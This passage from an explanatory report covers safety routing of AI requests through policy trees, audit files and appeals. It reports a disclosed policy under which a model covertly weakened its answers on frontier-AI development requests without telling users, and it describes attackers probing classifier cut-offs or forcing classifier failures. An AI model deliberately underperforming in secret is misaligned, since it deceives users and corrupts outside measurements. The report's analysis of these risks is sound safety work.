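| Insert a new level in the tree | 190 of 200 | 172 of 200 |

When a category was split in two, the model failed all four cases that needed the new distinction. In another test, a data retention limit was cut from 90 days to 30. The part of the model that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" still classified all six newly forbidden actions as compliant, although the model's separate safety output changed correctly. The samples are small, but they show that an auditor can't assume the system follows the text it displays.

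Reaching the right leaf didn't ensure the right judgement either. The model found the correct policy in all 41 compliance cases but judged safety correctly in only 18. It judged 33 correctly when it saw all the policies at once. A separate permission check decides whether an action may go ahead, and it doesn't read the leaf's policy, so tightening a rule in the tree changes the diagnosis but not what the agent is allowed to do.

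Once the features are fixed, a learned policy tree routes requests by simple comparisons, so anyone can calculate exactly which logged requests an edit would reroute. This advantage shrinks if a language model produces the features.

Hand-written signal rules, such as those in the vLLM Semantic Router, have the same strength and weakness. NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* describes a simple version in its Switchyard software. For coding agents, the rules send simple and medium requests to a weak model, and complex and reasoning requests to a strong one. But a classifier assigns these labels, and NVIDIA warns that "the classifier model and prompt determine the verdict". An optional setting keeps a session on the model chosen by its first confident verdict, so the current request may not explain why it went to that model. NVIDIA gives no accuracy figures for these rules.

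No published safety test compares a learned tree with a hand-written one. A provider can make the comparison itself, because held-out doubly robust scores can estimate the value of any rule. If a hand-written rule scores about as well as the learned tree and its writers can give a reason for each condition, it may be the better choice.

### Who should see the rule

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 set off a dispute about how much users should know. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, without notifying the user. According to the card's text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would limit its own effectiveness through methods such as modifying the prompt, rather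 than fall back to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms, and that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break them.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

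Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop.

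People can contest mistaken switches between models when the switches are visible. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that changes in September would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which addressed a major criticism from developers. That criticism would have been hard to make if the switches had been hidden. Hidden changes also distort measurements, because an outside tester may record a deliberately weakened answer as the standard model's best answer.

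The argument for secrecy is that an attacker can also use each notice to learn whether an attempt got through. An attacker who could adjust a request's risk score at will could locate a cut-off to within 0.01 in seven attempts. Hiding the switch slows this down, though a patient attacker could still try to detect it by comparing the quality of the answers.

Anthropic now makes probing more expensive by charging for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any output. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks. It chose these categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates, but some honest users will still pay for requests blocked by mistake.

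How much of a tree a provider can safely publish depends on how easily an attacker can change each feature. If verification is hard to fake, knowing that verified accounts keep the standard model helps an attacker far less than knowing the exact cut-off for a score that responds to wording. A reasonable policy is to tell every user when a switch happens and which model answered, publish the subjects and account conditions, and show exact cut-offs only to auditors. Secretly weakening answers is much harder to defend because it prevents the people affected from noticing an error.

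### The audit file

An auditor needs a file that makes it possible to check the tree without relying on the team that built it.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data and splits | dates, propensities, excluded subjects, how the team divided accounts, and every use of the held-out data |
| Reward | the value of $c$, who chose it, and the range over which the tree stays the same |
| Features | definitions, classifier versions, and sample requests near each cut-off |
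| Human-label checks | the classifier's errors for each arm and each important group |
| Leaves | share of traffic, arm, estimated effect and its interval |
| Rejected trees | near-equal trees, any hand-written rule and the better single arm, with the reasons for rejecting them |
| Failures | where requests go when a classifier gives no usable answer |
| Appeals | how users can challenge a decision, and the results by leaf and group |

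The team should save this material as it works. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. Under such a policy, a later auditor couldn't reread most exchanges, so the file would need to include the features, scores and labels, along with any examples the provider may lawfully keep.

In the invented example, the leaf entries might look like this if the estimates from the 10,000 held-out requests equaled the true effects and every harm label were correct.

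| Leaf (invented) | Share of traffic | Arm | Net gain from switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, unverified | 10% | safeguarded variant | +0.040 | 0.013 to 0.067 |
| Cyber, verified | 10% | standard model | −0.010 | −0.025 to 0.005 |
| Other | 80% | standard model | −0.0175 | −0.020 to −0.015 |

The interval for verified cyber requests includes zero, so the file shouldn't present that leaf as proof that switching them would be a mistake.

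An auditor can easily overlook the entry on failures because the tree has no branch for them. When a classification has low confidence, Switchyard sends the request to a default model. It does the same when the classifier fails, unless the operator changes that setting. In the built-in two-model policies, the default is the strong model. That default is sensible for a router that balances quality and cost, but a safety router that copied it would send requests to the standard model whenever its classifier failed.

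The best default depends on why the classifier fails. If a random outage affected all traffic in the invented example, the standard model would be the better default, because it does better than the safeguarded variant when one model handles every request. But an attacker may be able to cause a failure, perhaps with a very long or strangely encoded request. Such requests are much more dangerous than average and should go to the safeguarded variant. The provider should test both kinds of failure and record the results.

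Existing appeals processes don't suit routing decisions well. Anthropic's appeals page is for people who have lost their accounts. They have to log in to reach the form, and the page has a notice about slower replies than usual. For a diverted request, the company's help page offers a feedback button but no promise of an individual review. A routing appeal should let the user correct a wrong feature, such as an out-of-date verification status, and have a person check whether the classifier misread the subject. The provider should set a deadline for replying and restore the standard model for that work if the appeal succeeds. It should also count successful appeals by leaf and group, but it can't use these counts to estimate error rates, because many people who lose the standard model will never appeal.
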